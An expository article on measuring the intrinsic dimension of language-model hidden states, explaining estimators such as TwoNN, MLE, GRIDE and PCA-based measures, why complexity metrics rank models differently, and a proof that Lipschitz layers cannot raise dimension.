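# Intrinsic dimension of language model representations during training, and why complexity metrics rank the same models differently

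## What complexity metrics measure and what it means to rank models

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. A complexity metric summarises some aspect of the network as a single number, which is larger when that aspect takes more to describe. One common metric is the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the vectors the network computes while making a prediction. ID is roughly the number of coordinates needed to specify where a vector lies among its neighbours. Researchers use complexity metrics to compare finished models, and they also apply them to copies of one model saved at different points in training to work out what it learns and when.

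There are many complexity metrics. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which followed the language model BERT through its training, notes that they "can provide radically different rankings between models".

### From text to a point cloud

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model should put a high probability on "sugar". The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that went to the token which really came next; another name for it is surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/8 costs three and 1/1,024 costs ten. A model's loss is the average over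 many positions. (BERT fills in blanks in mid-sentence instead of continuing a text, but its loss works the same way.)

The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, often billions of them. Training begins from random weights. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining is the long initial run on general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter run that starts from the pretrained weights and uses narrower material, such as the questions and answers for one task.

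Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, and some publish them. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models: step 0, where the weights are still random, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then 1,000, 3,000 and every 10,000 steps from 13,000 to the end of training at 143,000. Without published checkpoints, nobody outside the developer could study how a model developed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a finished model is only a snapshot of a process, and that an explanation of why it developed some behaviour has to come from that process.

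Between input and prediction stands a stack of layers. Each token starts out as a vector, and every layer adds something to it. Most current models are transformers, in which a layer adds two things: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the output of a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

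$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell$ for the vectors after the attention step alone, and the formula leaves out some rescaling. A token's vector after a given layer is its representation, or hidden state, at that layer. All layers produce vectors of the same length, which, as Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, point out, makes comparisons between layers more dependable than in image networks whose layers differ in width.

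At each layer, a model produces one vector per token of text. Researchers who want one vector per text usually keep the last token's, because in a model that works from left to right, only the last position can draw on the whole text. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) used 10,000 passages of four consecutive Wikipedia sentences, each cut off at a chosen word in the fourth sentence. It ran them through Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates. This gives a table with 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns at each layer. Each row can be treated as the position of a point, so the table describes a point cloud.

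The ambient dimension of that cloud is 4,096 for any choice of passages. Its intrinsic dimension depends on how the points are arranged, which varies with the model, checkpoint, layer and passages, so "the intrinsic dimension of Qwen3-8B" is not a well-defined number without further details.

### Four objects that share one name

A model's reported complexity may be a property of its representations, its weights, the text, or a classifier trained on top.

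Two reasonable metrics of the complexity of representations can differ even on a single point cloud. For example, the positions of ants on a coiled garden hose have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the hose is enough to locate each ant. Their linear dimension, which counts the straight directions in which the positions spread out, is 3, because the coils extend in length, width and height.

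Some metrics of the weights describe how the loss responds when the weights change. If the loss is sensitive to only a few directions of change, the model is in one sense simpler than its number of weights suggests, just as a soup recipe with twenty quantities is simpler than it looks if only three of them need care. *Flatness After All?* (2025), for example, uses a matrix that approximates the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. One of its measures, a "soft" rank, roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves noticeably. Cruder metrics ignore the loss. The weight norm, for example, is the length of the weights treated as a single vector.

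Text has its own complexity, independent of any model. For example, "Tonight's winning lottery numbers are" is much harder to continue correctly than "Happy birthday to". *Know Your Limits* (2025) treats this as entropy intrinsic to language, the uncertainty inherent in predicting any next element. The choice of text also affects measurements meant to describe the model. In natural text, Osman and colleagues found that passages ending in nouns had a higher ID than passages ending in prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But their sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each class, with 400 passages per word and matched frequencies, the passages ending in prepositions had the higher ID in the same model. Biderman and colleagues list the general question as an open problem, asking which structures in hidden representations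 are surface patterns of the input and which reveal how the model processes it.

To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier on frozen representations, to predict for instance whether a word is a noun or a verb. The probe draws a boundary between the classes, like a line separating red and blue pins on a map. If a straight line separates the colours, the arrangement of the pins is simple. A line that can wind around individual pins will separate almost any arrangement, so the separation depends largely on the line's flexibility. Complexity here is a property of the boundary, but researchers still use it to make claims about the model, because a representation that needs only a simple probe looks better organised than one that needs an elaborate probe.

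These objects can move in different directions within a single training run. *Invariance before structure* (2026) reports two measures of compression on the same small networks of 500 units, one taken on the activity of the units and one on the weights. The networks' prediction error fell steadily throughout, and compression of the weights rose from the start. Compression of the activity fell to its lowest point by about epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then rose, lagging behind the weights by about 32 epochs. During those first ten epochs, the networks grew more complex by the activity measure and less complex by the weight measure, and both measurements were correct.

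### Ranking, and how to score agreement

Ranking means sorting items by a metric. The items may be different models, the checkpoints of one model, the layers of one checkpoint, or several datasets that pass through the same layer. The comparison of nouns and prepositions above is a ranking of two datasets. Joshi and colleagues ranked layers across 28 models and found that ID was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell again towards the end. A result about one kind of item does not carry over to another, so a metric may order layers sensibly and still be useless for choosing between models.

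Ranks are convenient because metrics come in different units. Nobody can subtract a weight norm from an intrinsic dimension, but anyone can check whether the two put the same model on top. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw values. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Here are five invented models:

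| Model | Intrinsic dimension | Rank | Weight norm | Rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 310 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 340 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 14 | 3 | 250 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 17 | 4 | 280 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 21 | 5 | 220 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 36. With $n$ models and no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 36}{5 \times 24} = -0.8.$$

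The two metrics rank the five models in nearly opposite orders. Model E is the most complex by intrinsic dimension and the simplest by weight norm.

Some studies instead use Kendall's tau, which compares how two metrics order each pair of models. The metrics in the table put two pairs (A and B, C and D) in the same order and the other eight in opposite orders, so tau is (2 − 8)/10, or −0.6. Both coefficients range from −1 to 1, but a tau of 0.6 does not indicate the same strength of agreement as a Spearman correlation of 0.6.

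We can also compare a metric's ranking of models with an external ranking, such as one based on benchmark scores or the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) describes the ideal as a metric for which, given any two trained models, the one with the higher complexity also has the larger gap. The soft rank in *Flatness After All?* comes fairly close, with a tau of 0.84. The trace and the largest eigenvalue, which also summarise the same matrix as a single number, do much worse.

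Five models are too few to conclude anything from how two metrics rank them. If the second metric ordered the models at random, 16 of the 120 possible orders, or about 13%, would give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020) warns against judging complexity measures on small sets of models and mentions a comparison of more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image networks.

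If two quantities each rise or fall steadily throughout a training run, their rank correlation across its checkpoints will be exactly 1 or −1, even if they are unrelated. A high correlation within one run is therefore weak evidence that they are related. The informative checkpoints are those where one of the quantities changes direction.

### Learning as compression

Much of this work is based on the idea that learning is a kind of compression. "Compression" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse.

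One meaning of "compression" concerns the text. A program that stores text can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, and the ideal code length for a token is its surprisal in bits. A model with a lower loss therefore produces a smaller file, so it is almost true by definition that training compresses in this sense. *Know Your Limits* describes large language models as by far the most effective compressors of language available.

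The other meaning concerns the representations, and it is a real hypothesis. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, compare a language model to an MP3 file, which saves space by dropping frequencies that people cannot hear. On their account a model keeps what helps it predict and discards the rest. They use a theory known as the Information Bottleneck. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the text that follows and $Z$ the representation. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the representation reveals about the input, and Conklin and colleagues call this complexity. The best representation minimises

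$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit of information about the output is worth. The theory predicts that training first adds information about the output and afterwards sheds information about the input that is of no use. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo2, an open model with public checkpoints, Conklin and colleagues found both phases, and the change from one to the other came roughly when the loss began to level off.

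If this is right, complexity should fall as a model comes to generalise, perhaps after an initial rise. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gathers other results that fit, including that image networks that generalise better have lower ID in their late layers. The support is uneven, though. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 went through the expansion but then failed to compress, drifting slowly away from the optimum. Across 47 finished models, lower complexity was associated with better benchmark scores, but the Spearman correlation was only −0.38. The ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$ correlated more strongly with the scores, at 0.52. Conklin and colleagues also cite earlier work on small networks in which the compression phase depended on the type of nonlinearity, and other work showing that networks can generalise without compressing.

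A model can get better at compressing its training text while getting worse at generalising. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) follows three small models as they learn an artificial grammar. Early in training, the number of bits needed to encode a string fell for both training strings and unseen strings. Later, in the largest model, it kept falling for training strings but rose a great deal for unseen ones. *Know Your Limits* proves a similar result, that training a model past the entropy of its training data makes it generalise worse.

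Suppose the intrinsic dimension falls and the weight norm rises between two checkpoints. Under the compression story, the first change is progress and the second is a setback. The metrics may disagree because they describe different objects, because they respond to different features of the same object, or because one of them doesn't measure what it is named for. What a researcher can learn about training from the disagreement, if anything, depends on which explanation is correct.

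## How a dimension is computed from hidden states

To measure an intrinsic dimension, a researcher picks texts, runs them through the model, decides which vectors to keep, measures the distances between those vectors, and puts the distances into a formula. Two studies that differ at any of these steps can report different dimensions for the same model.

### Which vectors go into the cloud

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, followed a typical procedure. They took three sizes of OPT, a family of open models, and more than twenty text collections, including film reviews, tweets, encyclopedia articles and computer code. They looked for collections of at least 10,000 texts, so that the estimates would be stable, and split any text too long for the model to read at once. After every layer they kept the vector of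 each text's last token, which gave one table per layer with a row for each text. Then they ran twelve estimators on each table. The estimated dimensions were around 10, while the vectors had between 1,024 and 4,096 coordinates.

For models that read from left to right, researchers usually use the vector of the last token, which is also the vector the model uses to predict what comes next. BERT reads in both directions, so the vector at any position can draw on the whole text. Researchers who study BERT often use the vector of a special marker at the start of every text, which serves as a summary for classification. Another option is to average the vectors of all positions.

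Some studies keep the hidden state of every token instead of only the last. This produces many points from few texts, but the points are not independent, because tokens in one sentence share a context and a common word like "the" appears thousands of times. The resulting cloud need not have the same dimension as a cloud of last tokens, since each point represents a word in its context rather than a whole passage.

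Each layer has its own dimension, so describing a model with a single number requires picking a layer or combining several. Cheng and colleagues reported the highest value across layers, which they treated as a conservative upper bound. Other researchers might use the last layer or an average, and the ranking of two models can easily change with that choice.

The embedding layer, which comes first, is a lookup table in many models, so all texts that end in the same token have the same vector there. The distance between these vectors is zero, so formulas that divide by the distance to the nearest neighbour fail. One remedy is to delete duplicate vectors before computing the dimension.

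Researchers almost always use ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, but rescaling the vectors first can change the estimate a great deal. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, applied an estimator called DANCo to 547 photographs of koalas. DANCo compares the distances and angles among neighbours with those in simulated clouds of known dimension. It gave 24.9 on the raw pixels and 72.2 after each photograph was rescaled to the same average brightness and contrast. These were images, and DANCo is unusually sensitive to differences in vector length because it uses angles. But hidden states also vary in length, and many models contain normalisation steps that even the lengths out, so it matters whether a researcher collects the vectors before such a step or after it, as Cheng and colleagues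 did.

### TwoNN

TwoNN (Facco et al., 2017) uses only two distances for each point, $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. Their ratio, $\mu = r_2/r_1$, is always at least 1.

The derivation assumes that the density of points is constant in the small region that reaches out to the second neighbour. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. Draw a ball around the point that just touches the second neighbour. Exactly one other point, the first neighbour, lies inside, and since the density is constant it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio $\mu$ is larger than some number $x$ when the first neighbour lies within a distance $r_2/x$ of the centre. That smaller ball holds a fraction $x^{-d}$ of the volume, so

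$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad F(x) = 1 - x^{-d},$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that the ratio is at most $x$. The density of points has dropped out. It may be high in one part of the cloud and low in another, provided it changes little between a point and its second neighbour.

It remains to find the $d$ that fits the observed ratios best. Differentiating $F$ gives the probability density $d\,x^{-(d+1)}$. For $N$ points with ratios $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$, treated as independent, the log-likelihood is

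$$N \ln d - (d+1)\sum_i \ln \mu_i.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

Suppose a cloud has five points with the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.60. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182, 0.300 and 0.470, which add up to 1.097. The estimated dimension is 5/1.097, or about 4.6.

Ratios closer to 1 have smaller logarithms and so give a higher dimension. If we replace each of the five ratios by its square root, every logarithm halves and the estimate doubles to 9.1. Ratios are closer to 1 in high dimensions because the volume of a ball grows faster with its radius. Increasing the radius by 10% adds 10% to the volume in one dimension (where a ball is a line segment), 21% in two and 159% in ten. The second neighbour therefore tends to be only slightly farther away than the first in high dimensions. Half of all ratios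 are below $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two, 1.07 in ten and 1.014 in fifty.

High dimensions are hard to measure. The typical ratio is 1.014 for 50 dimensions and 1.007 for 100, so a small change in the distances can have a large effect on the estimate.

Software packages don't all use the formula above. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, describes an older procedure that sorts the ratios, takes the fraction of ratios up to each one as an estimate of $F$, plots $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$, and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope of the line is the dimension, because $-\ln(1-F) = d \ln \mu$. The largest ratios are noisy, and the method's inventors advise dropping some of them before fitting. For the five ratios above, leaving out the largest (for which $1-F$ would be zero), the fit gives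 5.3, while the formula gives 4.6. Neither number is reliable, because the statistical error is roughly $d/\sqrt{N}$, which is 45% of the estimate with only five points. With 10,000 points the error is about 1%, and the two procedures should nearly agree if the assumption of constant density holds.

Changing the distance measure can distort the estimate more than changing the procedure. Some researchers compare hidden states by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If all vectors have length 1, this is half the square of the Euclidean distance. Each point keeps the same neighbours in the same order, but the ratios between distances are squared. Their logarithms therefore double, and TwoNN returns half the dimension it would return with Euclidean distance.

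### More neighbours, or farther ones

TwoNN throws away all distances beyond the second. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) that Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004 uses the first $k$. If $r_j$ is the distance from a point to its $j$-th neighbour, the estimate at that point is

$$\hat d_k = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so most of the $k$ nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the $k$th. The logarithms of the distance ratios are therefore small, which makes the estimate high.

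This gives one estimate per point, and these must be averaged. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean. MacKay and Ghahramani later showed that maximising the likelihood gives the harmonic mean, which is found by averaging the reciprocals and inverting the result. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the choice makes a large difference when $k$ is small, and the five ratios above show why. With $k = 2$, the estimates at the five points are 20.5, 10.5, 5.5, 3.3 and 2.1. Their ordinary mean is 8.4, and nearly half of that comes from the one point whose two neighbours are almost equally far away. Their harmonic mean is 4.6, which is the TwoNN estimate. TwoNN is therefore the MLE with $k = 2$ and the harmonic mean. To reproduce a result reported as "the MLE", a reader needs to know both $k$ and the type of mean.

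Using more neighbours reduces the variance of the estimate at each point. With a slight correction to the formula, the variance is about $d^2/(k-3)$ for $k$ neighbours and a true dimension of $d$. When $d$ is 10, the standard deviation at a single point is about 3.8 with ten neighbours and 1.0 with a hundred. But with more neighbours, the density has to be constant over a larger region.

GRIDE, a generalisation of TwoNN by Denti and colleagues (2022), goes back to a single ratio but lets the researcher choose which neighbours to compare. For the $n_1$-th and $n_2$-th neighbours, with $n_1 < n_2$, the ratio $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$ has the density

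$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{n_2 - n_1 - 1}}{\mu^{d(n_2-1)+1}\,B(n_2-n_1,\, n_1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant here. Setting $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ gives back the density for TwoNN. In general there is no neat formula for the best $d$, and a computer searches for it numerically. The usual convention is to make $n_2$ twice $n_1$. The principle is then easy to state: the number of points in a ball grows as $r^d$, so if it takes about 7% more radius to double the number of neighbours, the dimension is about 10.

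Osman and colleagues ran GRIDE six times on each cloud, with the farther neighbour at rank 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, also used six scales, but from the second neighbour to the 64th, and averaged the results. Both studies report a "GRIDE dimension" for hidden states of Pythia models, but their numbers are not directly comparable.

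The size of the neighbourhood sets the scale at which the dimension is measured. A piece of felt looks like a flat sheet at arm's length, but at the scale of its fibres it is a three-dimensional tangle. Noise has a similar effect on a point cloud, because small random displacements in all directions push short-range estimates up towards the ambient dimension. Estimates from farther neighbours are less affected. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding noise to 24 synthetic shapes of known dimension, scaled so that the typical displacement between two points was 40% of the distance to the tenth neighbour. A version of DANCo built around the nearest neighbour was off by 27.7% on average, while a version that used GRIDE's formula to compare the fifth and tenth neighbours was off by 17.6%. Without noise, the nearest-neighbour version was more accurate, with an error of 6.8% compared with 9.4%.

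A drawback of using more distant neighbours is that the neighbourhood may no longer be flat or evenly filled. For one test shape, a spiral curve in 13 dimensions, TwoNN correctly estimated the dimension as 1.0, but the MLE with ten neighbours estimated 1.6, presumably because some of those neighbours were on an adjacent turn of the spiral. In language data, the size of the neighbourhood also determines whether a point's neighbours all represent texts ending in the same word, which Osman and colleagues found can reverse a comparison.

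No neighborhood size is neutral, because larger neighborhoods reduce the effect of noise on the estimated dimension but increase the effect of curvature, and the hidden states of a language model may well have both. A plot of the estimate against neighborhood size is therefore more informative than any single value.

### Counting straight directions

Linear measures use the covariance matrix of the cloud instead of its neighbour distances. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the covariance matrix, called its spectrum. Dividing $\lambda_i$ by the sum of the eigenvalues gives $p_i$, the share of the variance along direction $i$.

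The coiled garden hose from earlier can be modeled as a helix with a radius of 1, a height of 2.45 and many turns. With enough points along it, TwoNN gives a dimension of 1. But the variance along each of the three axes is close to one half, so each axis has about a third of the total. Any linear measure that counts the directions needed to capture more than two thirds of the variance therefore gives a dimension of 3. Straightening the hose would reduce this linear dimension to 1 and leave the intrinsic dimension unchanged. A gap between the two kinds of measure therefore indicates curvature, provided both are accurate.

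Local PCA can get around this problem by applying PCA to small neighbourhoods, where a curve looks almost straight. But it needs a rule for which eigenvalues are large enough to count. Binnie and colleagues tried eight common rules on a helix with 5,000 points, and the average estimated dimension ranged from 0.0 to 3.0. Local PCA also can't find more than $k$ dimensions from $k$ neighbours. Ordinary PCA has a similar limit, so a cloud of 1,000 texts has a linear dimension of at most 999, even if the vectors have 4,096 coordinates.

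Researchers summarise the spectrum in four main ways.

**PCA with a variance cutoff** defines the dimension as the smallest number of principal components that together account for a chosen fraction of the variance in the hidden states, such as 90% or 99%.

**Participation ratio.** This is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals $m$ if $m$ directions share the variance equally. Because it squares each direction's share, the largest shares dominate and a long tail of small ones has little effect.

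**Effective rank.** This is the exponential of an entropy,

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

which also equals $m$ for $m$ equal shares but gives small ones more weight. The standard definition, due to Roy and Vetterli, uses singular values instead of variances. The singular values of a table are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the table multiplied by its own transpose. If the columns have been centred on zero, they are proportional to the square roots of the variances. The shares $p_i$ are then each singular value divided by the sum of them all. RankMe is this quantity for a table of representations. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, apply the same formula to a weight matrix, the one that turns the final hidden state into a score for each token, and divide by the largest possible value. An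 "effective rank" may therefore describe either weights or representations.

**Decay exponent.** In many clouds the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power of their rank, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. Plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, they form a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first when $\alpha$ is 1 and a hundredth when $\alpha$ is 2. A higher $\alpha$ means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions, so $\alpha$ moves in the opposite direction to the other measures. With 4,096 coordinates, the participation ratio is 48 when $\alpha$ is 1 and 2.5 when $\alpha$ is 2. The fitted value depends on which ranks are included in the fit, and it means little if the plotted points don't form a line.

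Hadfield summarises a line of work on weight matrices that uses $\alpha$ differently, for the exponent with which the density of eigenvalues falls off with their size. If the eigenvalues follow a power law in rank with exponent $\alpha$, that exponent is $1 + 1/\alpha$. A steeper spectrum therefore has a higher $\alpha$ in the rank convention and a lower one in the density convention.

The four measures can rank two models in opposite orders. For example, suppose model A has one direction with a share of 0.5 and fifty with 0.01 each, and model B has ten directions with 0.1 each.

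The squared shares of A sum to $0.25 + 50 \times 0.0001 = 0.255$, so its participation ratio is $1/0.255 = 3.9$. Those of B sum to 0.1, so its participation ratio is 10. Reaching 99% of the variance takes 50 directions in A (the large one and 49 of the small ones) and all ten in B. The entropy of A's shares is $0.5 \ln 2 + 0.5 \ln 100 = 2.65$, and its exponential is 14.1. For B, the exponential of the entropy is 10.

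| Measure | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 10 | B |
| PCA, 50% of variance | 1 | 5 | B |
| PCA, 99% of variance | 50 | 10 | A |
| Exponential of the entropy, variance shares | 14.1 | 10 | A |
| Exponential of the entropy, singular values (as in RankMe) | 44.8 | 10 | A |

These numbers are all correct, but they weight the variance differently. Half of A's variance lies in one direction, and the other half is spread thinly over fifty others. A therefore looks simple under measures that give most weight to the large shares and complex under measures that count the small ones. PCA alone gives conflicting results at cutoffs of 50% and 99%. RankMe gives A a much higher value than the entropy of the variances does, because taking square roots raises the small values relative to the large one. If the points had a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the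 models' intrinsic dimensions in the strict sense would be 51 and 10, since every direction with any variance counts in full once the neighbours are close enough. No realistic sample would have neighbours that close in 51 dimensions.

If we delete A's one large direction, fifty equal shares remain and the participation ratio rises from 3.9 to 50. Centring the data can have this effect in practice. PCA always subtracts the mean vector first. If effective rank is computed on the raw table instead, and the cloud lies far from the origin, the mean acts as one huge direction. Two papers could therefore apply the same formula to the same hidden states and report dimensions that differ several-fold, only because one centred the data.

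### Recovering a known dimension

Nobody knows the true dimension of a language model's hidden states, so researchers test estimators on synthetic shapes of known dimension. Huang and colleagues ran ten estimators on 24 such shapes, drawing twenty samples of 2,500 points from each. DANCo had the lowest mean error, at 6.3%, followed by TwoNN at 11.1%. The mean error was 18.8% for the MLE and 49.8% for local PCA. TwoNN's estimate was off by more than 10% in 44% of individual runs, and the MLE's in 60%.

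Most of the shapes have few dimensions, which makes the neighbour-based methods look better than they should. The dimension of a high-dimensional cube is harder to estimate. The table below gives mean estimates for 2,500 points. The GRIDE column comes from Binnie and colleagues, who used the best settings they found for each cube, and the other columns come from Huang and colleagues.

| True dimension | TwoNN | MLE | GRIDE | DANCo | Local PCA |
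|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| 17 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| 24 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| 70 | 40.2 | 35.7 | 40.1 | 70.6 | 71.0 |

The three estimators that rely only on neighbour distances are about 10% too low at 10 dimensions and more than 40% too low at 70. Adding data reduces this error very slowly. Increasing the sample from 625 to 5,000 points raised GRIDE's estimate for the largest cube from 38.4 to 41.8. Local PCA was close on the cubes because it returned the number of coordinates, which was one more than each cube's dimension. It also returned the number of coordinates, 3.0, for the helix in three dimensions.

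The underestimation occurs because, in high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbours are far away relative to the size of the data set. Suppose 2,500 points fill a 70-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. At that density, a ball would need a radius of about 1.9 to contain one point on average. The faces of the cube are only 0.5 from its centre, so most of that ball is outside the cube, where there are no points, and the assumption of constant density fails everywhere. Points also crowd towards the boundary. In a 70-dimensional ball, 97% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so nearly every point lacks neighbours on one side.

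DANCo avoids most of this problem because its simulated reference clouds have it too. It works less well when the data don't resemble those references, which are evenly filled balls. On a curved 12-dimensional shape, DANCo gave an estimate of 17.3, while TwoNN gave 13.3.

Neighbour-based estimators rank the cubes correctly, since every column of the table increases from top to bottom, but they can misrank different shapes. The common defence that a consistent underestimate preserves rankings therefore doesn't always hold. In the benchmark, TwoNN assigned 6.4 dimensions to a ten-dimensional shape with very uneven density and 7.3 to a nine-dimensional paraboloid, reversing their order. Correlation dimension, an older method that counts how many pairs of points lie within a given distance, ordered them correctly, but its estimates of 3.4 and 3.1 were much further from the true values.

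The estimate can also be too high. Binnie and colleagues compared a six-dimensional sphere with the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space, which also has six dimensions but takes 16 coordinates to write down. As they increased the number of neighbours, the MLE settled below 6 for the sphere and above 6 for the rotations. A researcher who knew only the estimates would conclude that the rotations were more complex. An estimated ID is therefore not a safe lower bound, though papers on neural networks often treat it as one. Schulte and Rügamer show that the underestimation grows drastically at the dimensions common in current models, and prove that the rise and fall of the estimates from layer to layer cannot reflect the true dimension.

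Tuning the settings may not solve this problem, because the true dimension of hidden states isn't known and so can't guide the tuning. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, propose a principled method for tuning the settings to each dataset. But Binnie and colleagues found that settings chosen because they did well on benchmark shapes were often overfitted to those shapes.

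Researchers can compare the estimators with each other on language data. Cheng and colleagues compared twelve and found that only one, expected simplex skewness, correlated significantly with all the others. It uses the volumes of small triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, drawn among neighbouring points. They used it for their main results. Agreement with other estimators is a reasonable ground for choosing one, but a weaker ground than accuracy, because estimators that rely on the same assumption can all be wrong together.

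Any finite set of points lies on some curve, if the curve can bend enough, so one could always claim that 10,000 hidden states have a dimension of 1. No estimator can remove this problem. Binnie and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution a dataset came from, not of the dataset itself. An estimate of it depends on assumptions about how sharply the underlying surface can bend.

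## What proofs say about intrinsic dimension estimates

Across the layers of a trained network, estimated ID usually rises and then falls. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) described this pattern in image classifiers, and later studies found it in very different models. In transformers trained on protein sequences, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) reports a peak in roughly the first third of the layers, then a quick drop to a plateau between 5 and 7. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN peaks of about 19 to 22 in six language models whose vectors had 768 to 2,048 coordinates.

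Schulte and Rügamer argue that, on the standard mathematical definitions of dimension, a layer of an ordinary network can't raise the dimension of its input. They are objecting to how researchers often interpret the estimates, which is that the rise reflects the network building abstract features and the fall reflects it discarding what it no longer needs for its output.

### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

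Their main theorem concerns the pointwise dimension. Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution that the points come from, and let $B(x,r)$ be the ball of radius $r$ around a point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

If the points fill a flat sheet evenly, halving the radius leaves a quarter of the probability in the ball, so $\mu(B(x,r))$ is proportional to $r^2$ and the limit is 2. TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE all estimate this limit from a finite sample, and differ only in how they do it.

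A map is Lipschitz if there is a finite constant $L$, however large, such that the map never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of $L$. Linear layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, normalisation and the addition of a layer's output to its input are all Lipschitz. Applying Lipschitz maps in sequence gives another Lipschitz map.

The proof is short. Let $y = f(x)$, and let $\nu$ be the distribution of the points after the map.

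1. Every point within a distance $r/L$ of $x$ lands within $r$ of $y$.
2. The ball around $y$ therefore holds at least as much probability as the smaller ball around $x$, so $\nu(B(y,r)) \ge \mu(B(x,r/L))$.
3. Take logarithms and divide by $\log r$. Since $\log r$ is negative for small $r$, the inequality turns round:

$$\frac{\log \nu(B(y,r))}{\log r} \le \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r/L))}{\log r}.$$

4. As $r$ shrinks, $\log(r/L) = \log r - \log L$ differs from $\log r$ by a constant that matters less and less. The right-hand side therefore tends to $d_\mu(x)$, which gives $d_\nu(y) \le d_\mu(x)$.

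The dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for the Hausdorff dimension, which describes a whole set instead of a single point. Continuity alone would not guarantee this. A space-filling curve maps a line segment continuously onto a square, but no constant $L$ exists for it, because the factor by which it separates some nearby points grows without bound as the points get closer.

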